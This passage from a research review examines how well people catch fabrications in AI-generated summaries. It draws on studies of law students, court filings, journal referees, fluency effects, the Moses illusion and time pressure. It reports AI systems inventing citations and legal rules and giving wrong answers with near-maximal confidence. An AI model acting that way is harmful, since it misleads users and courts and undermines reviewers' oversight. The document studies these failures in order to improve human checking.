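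Nonexistent sources were rare. Perhaps the students checked that each source existed but did not read it, since reading would have taken much longer. The AI systems may also have seldom invented sources for this topic.

Alimardani's explanation is "verification drift". Users start out cautious because they know that AI systems make mistakes. As they read one polished, authoritative passage after another, they come to trust the output and checking begins to seem unnecessary. This is plausible, but he observed only the errors in finished assignments, and the gradual change in trust is his interpretation of them. A student who never intended to check, ran out of time, or opened the source and misread it would leave the same errors. To observe the drift, researchers would have to record which statements each student checked and see whether students checked less as they worked. The University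 of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* says that Alimardani attributes only part of the problem to drift.

Alimardani's experience of marking the assignments may be more useful than his theory. He writes that he initially overlooked several plausible inaccuracies and found them only when he compared every claim with its cited source, which took several hours per assignment. He thinks he would have missed many of the problems if he had not been doing the study. This is one person's recollection, without numbers, but the same reader read the same texts both times and opened the sources only the second time. If he had recorded what he found on each reading, he could have calculated a detection rate for an experienced lecturer marking in the ordinary way.

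### What students and lawyers say about their own checking

Surveys can reach far more people than Alimardani could, but they record what people say they do. John, Singh and Panachakel surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Of these students, 52.6% said they checked AI output against other sources only "sometimes", although 81.6% knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could put them in contempt.

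The survey also asked whether students had come across a fake citation from an AI system. The 160 students who had done so several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 on how often they checked citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who said they had never come across one. John and colleagues tentatively suggest that students become more careful after a bad experience. It is at least as likely that students find fake citations because they check, while those who don't check mostly believe they have never seen any. John and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time can't establish which came first.

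Even if the students answered honestly, the detection rate would be unknown, because someone can check every citation and still miss most errors, for example by confirming that each case exists without reading it. The researchers also recruited students they could easily reach, so the percentages may not apply to Indian law students generally.

In another part of the same work, John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each system to rate its confidence in every answer. Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on all 19. A student who checked only low-confidence answers would have caught none of them. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach of contract in a case where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. Seven days sounds reasonable to someone who does not know the rule, but a student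 who checked the relevant section of the statute would see the mistake.

The public defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed had stricter standards, and all 17 stressed that a person must verify what an AI system produces. Some said they would use AI for a first pass through recorded evidence and still watch the recordings themselves. Others would search an AI transcript for a keyword and then play the recording at that point to confirm the words. This second method catches distortions in the passages the search finds, but if the transcript has left out the keyword or replaced it with another word, the search won't lead the lawyer to that part of the recording.

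These interviews are better evidence of principles than of habits, since 59% of the interviewees had not used AI for work. One interviewee expected people short of time to be tempted to accept AI output at face value, and wanted regulation to make sure a person checks it.

### Fabrications that reached a court

Cheong and colleagues cite a tracker that, by April 2026, had documented 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations, involving 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and report that the number is growing each year despite court penalties.

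A lawyer with access to a legal database can easily look up a case, so when a filing cites an invented one, probably nobody checked. These incidents are therefore a poor guide to how many errors lawyers miss when they do check, but they are good evidence that a professional's signature doesn't guarantee any checking took place.

The number of cases could be growing because AI is more widely used, because lawyers check its output less carefully or because courts have learned what to look for. The totals probably undercount filings that misdescribe real decisions, since a judge or opposing lawyer can discover the error only by reading the decision. An analysis of 114 cases of AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that they overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners or small firms. These lawyers may have no colleague to review their work, but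 they may also use AI more or submit many of the filings. The number of cases alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Liu and colleagues have already prepared much of what a proper test of lawyers would need. They planted citation errors in 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and used the excerpts to test AI checkers. The best result they highlight comes from OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could take many steps, such as searches, before it answered. It found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. F1 combines the detection rate, R, with precision, P, which is the share of warnings that are correct:

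F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A recall of 0.844 and an F1 score of 0.55 imply a precision of about 0.41. If both figures describe the same set of warnings, nearly six in ten were false alarms. A lawyer using such a checker would still have to look into every warning, and the AI models had difficulty detecting subtle errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool meant to help the human reader more directly by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony. Researchers could measure practising lawyers' detection and false-alarm rates by giving them the excerpts prepared by Liu and colleagues, a legal database and a realistic deadline.

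### Journal referees and planted errors

Researchers have tested journal referees, the experts who advise editors on whether to publish a paper, in this way. In three experiments, researchers planted errors in medical manuscripts, sent the manuscripts out for review and counted how many of the errors the referees mentioned.

| Experiment | Referees | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
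| Godlee and colleagues (1998) | 221 returned a report | 8 | 2 on average (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues (1998) | 262 received the manuscript | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues (2008) | 418 to 522 for each of three papers | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.6 to 3.0 major errors on average (29% to 33%) |

No referee in the experiment by Godlee and colleagues found more than five of the eight errors, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of peer review. Some of those referees did not know that the paper was a test. The referees in the Schroter experiment did know, and had three weeks to complete a review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that they read published reports of clinical trials to which the researchers had added the errors. The two experiments had similar results even though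 the manuscripts, the errors and the referees' knowledge of the test differed.

Referees do no better at catching errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, such as missing details about how the researchers ran the trial.

Individual referees differed widely from these averages. The lowest average in the Schroter experiment was 2.58 errors out of nine, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives its standard deviation as 1.9. If every referee had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would be √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. Luck alone therefore does not explain the spread, and some referees were more thorough, or at least wrote more thorough reports. An organisation that knows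 only its average detection rate may have some reviewers who catch most errors and others who catch almost none.

Several referees catch more errors than one, but still miss many. If each independently catches 29% of errors, two will catch about 50% between them and three about 64%. The real figures will be lower if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because the second referee will then tend to miss the same errors as the first.

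These rates probably understate how much referees notice. The researchers could count only the errors that referees mentioned, and a referee who finds a fatal flaw early may recommend rejection without listing the other errors. Referees also lack the underlying data. Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, they often have to rely on their own judgement, in this case about whether a method was sound.

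One of the planted errors resembles a fabrication in a summary. In an experiment, evidently the one by Baxt and colleagues, referees reviewed a fictitious manuscript whose conclusions did not follow from its results. They could have compared the two, but *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% did not notice the mismatch. About a third did, which is close to the rate for major errors overall. This is only one error in one manuscript, but it suggests that experts do not always check a claim against the evidence in front of them.

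Refereeing is only one way of checking documents. Auditors, journalists, consultants and civil servants may catch more or fewer fabrications than referees do, particularly where their job is to trace each statement back to a record.

### Is AI text harder to check than human text?

If an experiment found that lawyers catch only 30% of the fabrications in AI summaries, the AI would not necessarily be to blame. Medical referees caught about the same share of major errors in manuscripts that no language model had touched, so a low detection rate may be normal when a busy expert reads a long document. To attribute the low rate to AI, researchers would need to compare AI text with human text on the same material and know how many errors each contained. The comparison of hospital summaries by Small and colleagues included both kinds of text but lacked the error counts.

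There is still some reason to suspect that AI text is harder to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The judgments they wrote for one part of the exam looked legally valid at first glance, even to the exam jury. On closer marking, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and the faults included citations of statutes that do not exist. The researchers did not report how often the jury was misled, and a well-written judgment by a human candidate might have made the same first impression.

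Reviewers may also miss more errors in AI work if they spot-check it as they would a person's, even if each error is no harder to see. A lawyer who cites a case has usually read at least part of it, so the citation is some evidence that the case is relevant. A supervisor who checks five of a junior colleague's 25 citations and finds them accurate can reasonably worry less about the other 20, because the check shows something about how the colleague works. The same check is less reassuring with a language model, which can describe five cases correctly and then attribute to the sixth a ruling that the court never made.

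## Does fluent writing make a false statement harder to notice?

Language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Reviewers might miss more errors in fluent text for three reasons: they may believe it more readily, they may check it less, or it may lack the clumsy wording that often signals an error. Each reason needs its own evidence, because reviewers may still check a sentence they find convincing, and even if they distrust a sentence, they may not know which part to check without clumsy wording to guide them.

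### Believing fluent text

People are somewhat more likely to accept a statement if it is easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe an experiment in which participants more often judged statements true, such as one placing the city of Osorno in Chile, when the print colour contrasted clearly with the background. In another, participants believed "woes unite foes" more than "woes unite enemies", which doesn't rhyme. The usual explanation is that easy-to-read statements feel familiar, and people assume that others believe familiar claims.

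Most people don't know where Osorno is, so even a faint sense of familiarity can sway their judgement of a statement about its location. A reviewer who hasn't opened the source is in a similar position when judging a plausible fabrication. But fluency presumably makes true statements more believable too. If it affects both equally, it shifts the reviewer's criterion without changing sensitivity, so a reviewer reading a fluent summary will catch fewer fabrications and also raise fewer false alarms.

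Experiments with AI text suggest that people find it persuasive, though not necessarily because it is easy to read. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) showed members of the British public short pieces of legal advice, some by lawyers and some by ChatGPT, and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how confident they would feel acting on each. The 50 participants who were not told who had written what gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 participants, who knew the source of each piece, gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, too close to show a preference.

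ChatGPT's advice was harder to read than the lawyers' by a standard readability formula, and shorter, averaging 124 words to their 170. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, and note that lawyers tend to hedge while language models often sound overconfident. The advice also differed in substance. When one client asked about a council's refusal to allow a coloured metal fence, ChatGPT advised complying, whereas the lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material. Nobody assessed the accuracy of the advice, so participants may sometimes have preferred the better answer.

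Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research finding that people trust fluent, well-structured output more, whether or not it is accurate. People also tend to trust answers that include references, even invented or irrelevant ones, until they check them and find they are wrong. A reviewer may therefore need to be as wary of a tidy summary with citations as of one without.

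### The Moses illusion

People can miss an error even when they know the correct fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after experiments that Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, then asked them a set of questions, four of which contained a wrong name. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the right names. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, participants still missed 26.5% of the errors.

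Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the illusion on 98 students with 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question offered "can't say" as an answer, and the instructions explained when to use it. The students gave the expected wrong answer to 49% of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for 39%. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the sound questions. The two "can't say" rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.

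Some of those students probably didn't know the right names. A separate group of 120 people correctly answered 69.7% of open questions about the underlying facts. If the students knew as much as this group, and gave the expected wrong answer whenever they didn't know a fact, they would still have missed about 26% of the errors they knew enough to catch.

Reder and Kusbit tested whether participants notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. They told some participants to overlook small faults and others to take every question literally. If people noticed the faults anyway, overlooking them would take an extra step and should be harder, but participants found it easier, so politeness doesn't explain the illusion either. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money on their answers, which reduced the illusion only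 slightly. Most of the problem therefore seems to be that people can't spot the error, rather than that they don't try hard enough.

The leading explanation is partial matching. A reader compares a sentence with memory and accepts it if enough of it matches. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands, and water features in both their stories, so Moses fits well enough. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that tabulates two decades of this research, lists a Dutch experiment in which participants missed 29% of wrong names that were closely related to the right one and 16% of more distant ones.

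This matters for AI summaries because language models often make errors that are close in meaning to the truth. The hospital summary described earlier, which turned a former drinker who had never smoked into a former smoker, contains the same kind of error as the Moses question. Doctors record drinking and smoking in the same part of a patient's history, so a reader who remembers only that the patient used to have a bad habit may not notice the mistake.

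An error can also be harder to notice when it fits the surrounding story. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of participants noticed that survivors do not need burying, depending on the wording. For a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% noticed. Burial fits most people's idea of a plane crash, and this seems to be enough to make many of them miss the error.

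### Where the error sits in the sentence

Sentence structure can also make an error harder to notice. In experiments by Baker and Wagner that Büttner lists, participants underlined false information in short paragraphs. They found 80% of it in the main clauses of complex sentences and 69% in subordinate clauses. Brédart and Modolo, working in French, used sentences that put one phrase in focus, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Participants missed 9.2% of wrong names when the name was in focus and 34.1% when something else was.

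A fabrication can easily appear in the less noticeable part of a sentence. In the metformin summary described earlier, the main statement, that a doctor had raised the dose, was true, but the reason attached to it was fabricated. A reviewer who verifies the dose may feel that they have confirmed the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence in two would make the reason a separate claim to check, though Baker and Wagner's 11-point difference suggests that reviewers would still miss many errors.

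Knowing the source well may protect a reviewer less than expected. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts shortly before the test. Participants missed 31% of the wrong terms for facts they had just studied, compared with 35% for facts they had not. Studying made their answers faster and more accurate overall, but did little to help them notice substitutions. This is discouraging for anyone who reads a file and then reviews the summary from memory. Field expertise may help more. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, investigated whether people still miss such errors in their own subject, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite their work as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion.

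All of these experiments involve errors that conflict with something the reader already knows, whereas a purely invented detail may conflict with nothing.

### Checking fluent text less

The Moses illusion depends mainly on meaning, but Song and Schwarz tested whether easy reading strengthens it. They gave 32 undergraduates two questions each, printed in either clear black type or a grey script that was harder to read. One was the Moses question, and the other, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In a second experiment, 60 undergraduates got a similar pair, in which the faulty question asked what swallowed Joshua (the biblical story is about Jonah).

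| Response | Easy-to-read type | Hard-to-read type |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question: "two" | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses question: "can't say" | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Joshua question: "fish" or "whale" | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua question: "can't say" | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Sound question, first experiment: "Switzerland" | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
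| Sound question, second experiment: "Switzerland" | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A hard-to-read font reduced the illusion in both experiments, but it also reduced correct answers to the question that contained no error, by the same amount in the first experiment. Song and Schwarz conclude that participants relied less on the first answer that came to mind. This helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. A hard-to-read font would therefore be a poor safeguard for summaries, which consist mostly of accurate statements.

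The results are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Song and Schwarz report p-values below 0.02 and 0.04 for the drop in illusory answers. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.05 for the first experiment and 0.10 for the second. Both experiments found a drop, which is some evidence for the effect, but each used only one faulty question.

Much larger tests have cast doubt on the idea that difficult type makes people think harder. A well-known experiment found that people solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the print was hard to read. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number solved. Difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, but the researchers found little sign that they prompted more analytical reasoning, and no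 group or setting in which they helped. Noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a puzzle, so the Moses result could still hold. But its explanation assumes that difficult reading makes people think harder, which now looks doubtful.

None of these participants had a source to consult. A reviewer checks a statement by opening the source file and finding the relevant passage. Alimardani's theory of verification drift assumes that fluent text makes people less likely to do this, but the font experiments did not measure whether it does.

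### Errors without a sign

Odd wording, like "grown mass" in the dictated hospital notes, can alert a reader to an error, but a language model's factual errors are more likely to be fluently worded.

A program that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them after review if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose a reviewer checks only the sentences that seem odd and corrects every error found that way. An older program makes 20 errors in a long summary, 15 of them oddly worded, so five survive. A better program makes eight errors, only one of them oddly worded, so seven survive. The reviewer may not notice that the reviewed summary is worse, because the text looks cleaner and needs fewer corrections.

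In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used them, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign of a hallucination, and 5% said they relied on intuition or common sense.

Poor content quality is a broad category. One participant's example was answers that were inconsistent or wrong, which concerns substance more than style. The survey suggests that many people spot hallucinations because something in the answer looks bad, but it doesn't show that clumsy language is what they notice. If an error looked fine, those people would have nothing to alert them to it.

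This survey will also make visible signs look more dependable than they are, because users can't report hallucinations they didn't notice. Someone who has met ten hallucinations and recognised only the three that were obviously poor will truthfully report that poor quality gave them away, but that answer leaves out the other seven. Another 18% of users said they had not experienced hallucinations, and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule out having been affected, which is probably the most accurate answer most users could give.

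Ryser and colleagues recommend that users consider their intuition when deciding how much to trust an answer. This advice is reasonable for catching absurd claims, but it could do harm when a fabrication is plausible, because a reviewer who senses nothing wrong may take that as a reason not to open the source.

### Recognising AI authorship

If readers could tell that a language model had written a text, they could at least decide to check it more carefully. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested whether people with experience of machine learning research could tell. They used three versions of summaries of machine learning papers: the researchers' original, one written entirely by a language model, and the original as edited by the model. In the part of the study where participants had to guess, 33 of them made 98 judgements and were right 35 times (36%), compared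 with about 33% expected from random guessing.

Participants recognised only three of the 33 summaries that the model wrote alone, and attributed 20 to a human working alone. One participant praised an AI-written summary as the work of an educated researcher with a clear understanding of the problem. Others took awkward phrasing by human researchers as a sign of AI. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even when Meta released it in 2024, so a model doesn't have to be especially capable to cause this confusion.

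Readers of the legal advice did slightly better. When Schneiders and colleagues asked 110 people to judge whether a lawyer or a language model had written each piece, the participants achieved an AUC of 0.59. Given one piece of each kind, a participant would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By contrast, the clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* identified the author correctly about 90% of the time. People can evidently learn to recognise some kinds of AI text, perhaps when its format differs from what colleagues usually write, but an organisation can't rely on its reviewers to do so.

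In a formal review, a label can show that a summary is AI-generated. But when someone pastes AI text into their own report, the next reader may take it for a colleague's work and assume that the colleague has read the source. Even correctly guessing that AI wrote the text doesn't show which statement is false. Labels also don't prevent people from following bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

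### What a direct test would need

According to the same review, it is plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but this was "not tested directly in the studies identified". The review mainly covers experiments in which clinicians made diagnoses, and its single author excluded preprints as sources of data, so the search would have missed most research on how people read. But the experiments above didn't directly test the effect of fluent AI language either. The font experiments had no AI output, the legal-advice experiments didn't establish which advice was accurate, and the authorship experiment didn't ask readers to find errors.

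To test this directly, researchers would add a few fabrications to an AI summary, then produce a fluent version and an awkward version that make the same claims. Independent readers would confirm that only the ease of reading had changed. Length and confidence of tone would have to stay the same or vary separately, because ChatGPT's legal advice differed from the lawyers' in ease of reading, length and confidence all at once. Professionals would then review the summaries with the source available, while software recorded which passages they opened and for how long.

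A third version would put the awkward wording only in the fabricated sentences. The three explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People believe fluent text more | Reviewers of the fluent version object less often to fabrications and to accurate statements, even though they open the source as often |
| People check fluent text less | Reviewers of the fluent version open the source less often or more briefly, and the difference in detection disappears if everyone has to read the relevant passages |
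| Fluent text lacks signs of error | Reviewers catch more fabrications when only the fabricated sentences are awkward, but not when the whole summary is |

More than one explanation could be right. The test would have to be much larger than the font experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of fabrications caught, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of fabrications for each version. Each reviewer could judge several, but judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the total would have to be higher.

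## What does time pressure do to checking?

The time needed to check a whole summary is the number of claims multiplied by the average time needed to find and read each claim's source. If a summary contains 40 claims and each takes 45 seconds, the full check takes 30 minutes. A reviewer with five minutes can check six or seven claims, about a sixth of the summary, even if the deadline doesn't affect their judgement. Researchers have mostly studied instead whether time pressure makes people defer to a machine more readily, and their results conflict.

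### How long a full check takes

Forty claims is a realistic number for a clinical summary. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025) split 104 summaries into 3,786 propositions, an average of 36 each, to test a fact-checking program. The 45 seconds is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on the length of the file.

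Experts who label errors for research can need much longer than 30 minutes. In *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI* (2024), researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the healthcare company Mendel had GPT-4o and Llama-3 write 500-word summaries of 50 detailed medical notes. A well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one summary, according to the trade news site Clinical Trials Arena.

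That labelling involved more than an ordinary review would. The researchers separated incorrect statements from statements too general for the source, and sorted errors by the part of the medical note they concerned: patient details, history, symptoms and procedures, instructions about medicines, or follow-up. They found incorrect information in 21 of the GPT-4o summaries and 19 of the Llama-3 summaries, and over-general information in 50 and 47 respectively. Nearly every summary therefore contained something to record and classify, whereas a doctor approving a summary might reasonably ignore a harmless generalisation.

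Mendel also had a commercial interest in the result, because the study presented its error-detection system, Hypercube, as a way to reduce the cost of human labelling. Hypercube overestimated the number of hallucinations, but it also found some that the human experts had missed even though they checked slowly.

Medical experts worked much faster in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), taking 12 to 18 minutes per summary to label hallucinations in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Differences in source length and label detail could easily account for the gap. But a reviewer with five minutes would have less than half the time even the faster experts took.

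### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who receive AI advice. Their 28 participants worked in pathology, 25 as pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumour DNA.

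Participants judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The system was a working program that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), a participant who had been right without AI moved to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led a participant to fix a mistake.

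The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. The share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned is higher. It would be 25% if participants had initially been right and the AI wrong in 150 cases, or 15% if there were 250 such cases. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since a person who says 24% one day may well say 27% a fortnight later. A further round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

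The time limit did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it did change some other results.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI output | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error in all AI-aided estimates | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
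| Reliance on the AI estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Reliance here is how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (they ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it). Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI says 40%. Reliance of 0.48 gives a final answer of 29.6%, and reliance of 0.54 gives 30.8%. Both answers are above the 25% threshold, so reliance can rise without overturning any more judgements.

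The rise in reliance is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The evidence that errors are larger under time pressure is weaker, because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition and the errors vary widely. A simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.19. The identical counts of 19 are also weak evidence of no change, since an experiment of this size could miss a true change of about four percentage points in either direction.

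AI advice still helped on average. Participants with a ten-second limit and the AI's estimate made smaller errors than those with no time limit and no AI. The limit may not have been very demanding, because pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance. Rosbach and colleagues note that real time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown on each image does not reproduce.

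### Do people rely on machines more when rushed?

Several other experiments have found that people rely more on automated aids when they have less time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and those with less time depended on it more. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result by Rice and Keller (2009), whose participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid when they had enough time, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Because relying more on a machine can improve performance, an experiment has to look at cases where the machine is wrong to show that time pressure makes people miss errors.

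Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied time pressure using logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was inferior or wrong.

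In an experiment with 316 people, some participants saw timers, including one that advised spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle. Among those who saw a recommendation before answering, agreement with poor recommendations was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Their average time per puzzle was 76 seconds without timers and 41 seconds with them. Among those who answered first and then saw the recommendation, agreement with poor recommendations rose only from 36% to 44%.

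Some of this agreement was probably coincidence, because people can reach the same poor answer on their own. Participants without AI also made more mistakes when timed, so such coincidences may have become more common. But coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the increase was larger when the recommendation came first.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found that timers did not significantly increase agreement with poor recommendations. When the recommendation was shown first, people agreed with poor ones 56% of the time with timers and 51% without. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They kept working faster after a timer was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers do the same at work, they may keep checking quickly after a busy week ends.

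An experiment on missile strikes is closer to military planning but provides less evidence about missed errors. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to match missiles to missions. Participants could use an automated planner whose solutions always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best available. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds of heavier use of the planner, with no significant change in the quality of the plans. But the new orders were a reason to run the planner again even without a tight deadline. Some participants said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think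 straight, so a deadline can also lead people to use a tool less.

Researchers often cite *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) on the other side of the dispute. Participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, having less time worsened performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, having less time worsened performance only for people working without the aid. Rosbach and colleagues read this work as showing reduced reliance under time pressure. However, Rieger and Manzey's main results concern performance, which can fall because people follow bad advice, reject good advice or see less of the image.

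Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) provide a clearer counterexample in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make that decision. The effect of the time they had to look at the problem beforehand varied by task.

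### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict probably comes from what people see first. People need time to move away from an initial answer, whether it is the machine's or their own, so a deadline would favour whichever came first. This fits the larger increase that Swaroop and colleagues found when the recommendation came before the participant's answer, and Cao and colleagues' finding that rushed people stuck more closely to their own answers. Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time made people less likely to accept an AI recommendation over their own knowledge.

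This explanation can still fit the pathology experiment, even though participants made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. The rounds were two weeks apart, and few people would remember their exact figures for 20 images, so the AI's estimate was probably the first number they had in mind. A reviewer who receives a finished summary is in a similar position, unless they have read the file and formed their own view of it.

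The effort of checking may matter too. Working through an alien's rules took participants more than a minute without a timer, so accepting the recommendation could save a lot of time. A pathologist saves very little time by accepting an AI estimate, since making their own takes only seconds. If this explanation is right, time pressure should increase reliance most where checking is slow, as with a long file. Swaroop and colleagues' experiment could help test this, because it gave participants a random mix of easy and hard puzzles, both with and without timers. But the agreement figures above combine the two kinds of puzzle, so they don't show whether timers increased reliance more on the hard ones.

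The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. A luggage screener decides whether a bag is safe, while a pathologist estimates a number between 0 and 100. A small shift towards the AI's answer changes the pathologist's estimate but might never change the screener's yes-or-no decision.

Researchers still disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine for tasks that depend on judgement. It seems most likely to do so when people see the machine's answer first and working out their own takes effort.

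### Checking sources before a deadline

The dispute matters less when reviewers check claims against a source, because limiting their time limits how many claims they can check. Suppose two of the 40 claims in the summary are plausible fabrications, and a reviewer has time to check seven claims chosen at random. The chance of checking neither fabrication is about 68%, and the chance of checking both is under 3%. These odds are the same for sceptical and trusting reviewers if both check seven claims.

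The odds of catching a fabrication may be worse, because confirming that a claim has no support means searching the whole file. An average of 45 seconds per claim could mean 30 seconds for each of the 38 supported claims and five and a half minutes for each of the two fabrications. A reviewer with five minutes could then start with a fabrication and run out of time before finishing the search.

If a reviewer runs out of time to confirm a claim and assumes that the supporting passage is somewhere in the file, a fabricated claim survives even though the reviewer chose to check it. Rejecting every claim they can't confirm in time removes more fabrications, but also rejects true claims whose supporting passages are hard to find. Reviewers could instead mark these claims as unconfirmed, so that the next reader at least knows nobody has verified them.

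A reviewer who tries to look at all 40 claims in five minutes has seven and a half seconds for each, which is enough to read a claim and consider whether it sounds right but rarely enough to find its source. Plausible fabrications sound right, so this review would mostly catch implausible ones.

A better use of five minutes is to check the claims the decision depends on. If only six or seven claims could change a patient's treatment, a doctor may have time to check all of them. This works less well when many claims matter, or when the reviewer has much less than five minutes, as in some reported approvals of strikes. The reviewer also has to know which claims matter before checking any, and a fabrication can make an important question look settled.

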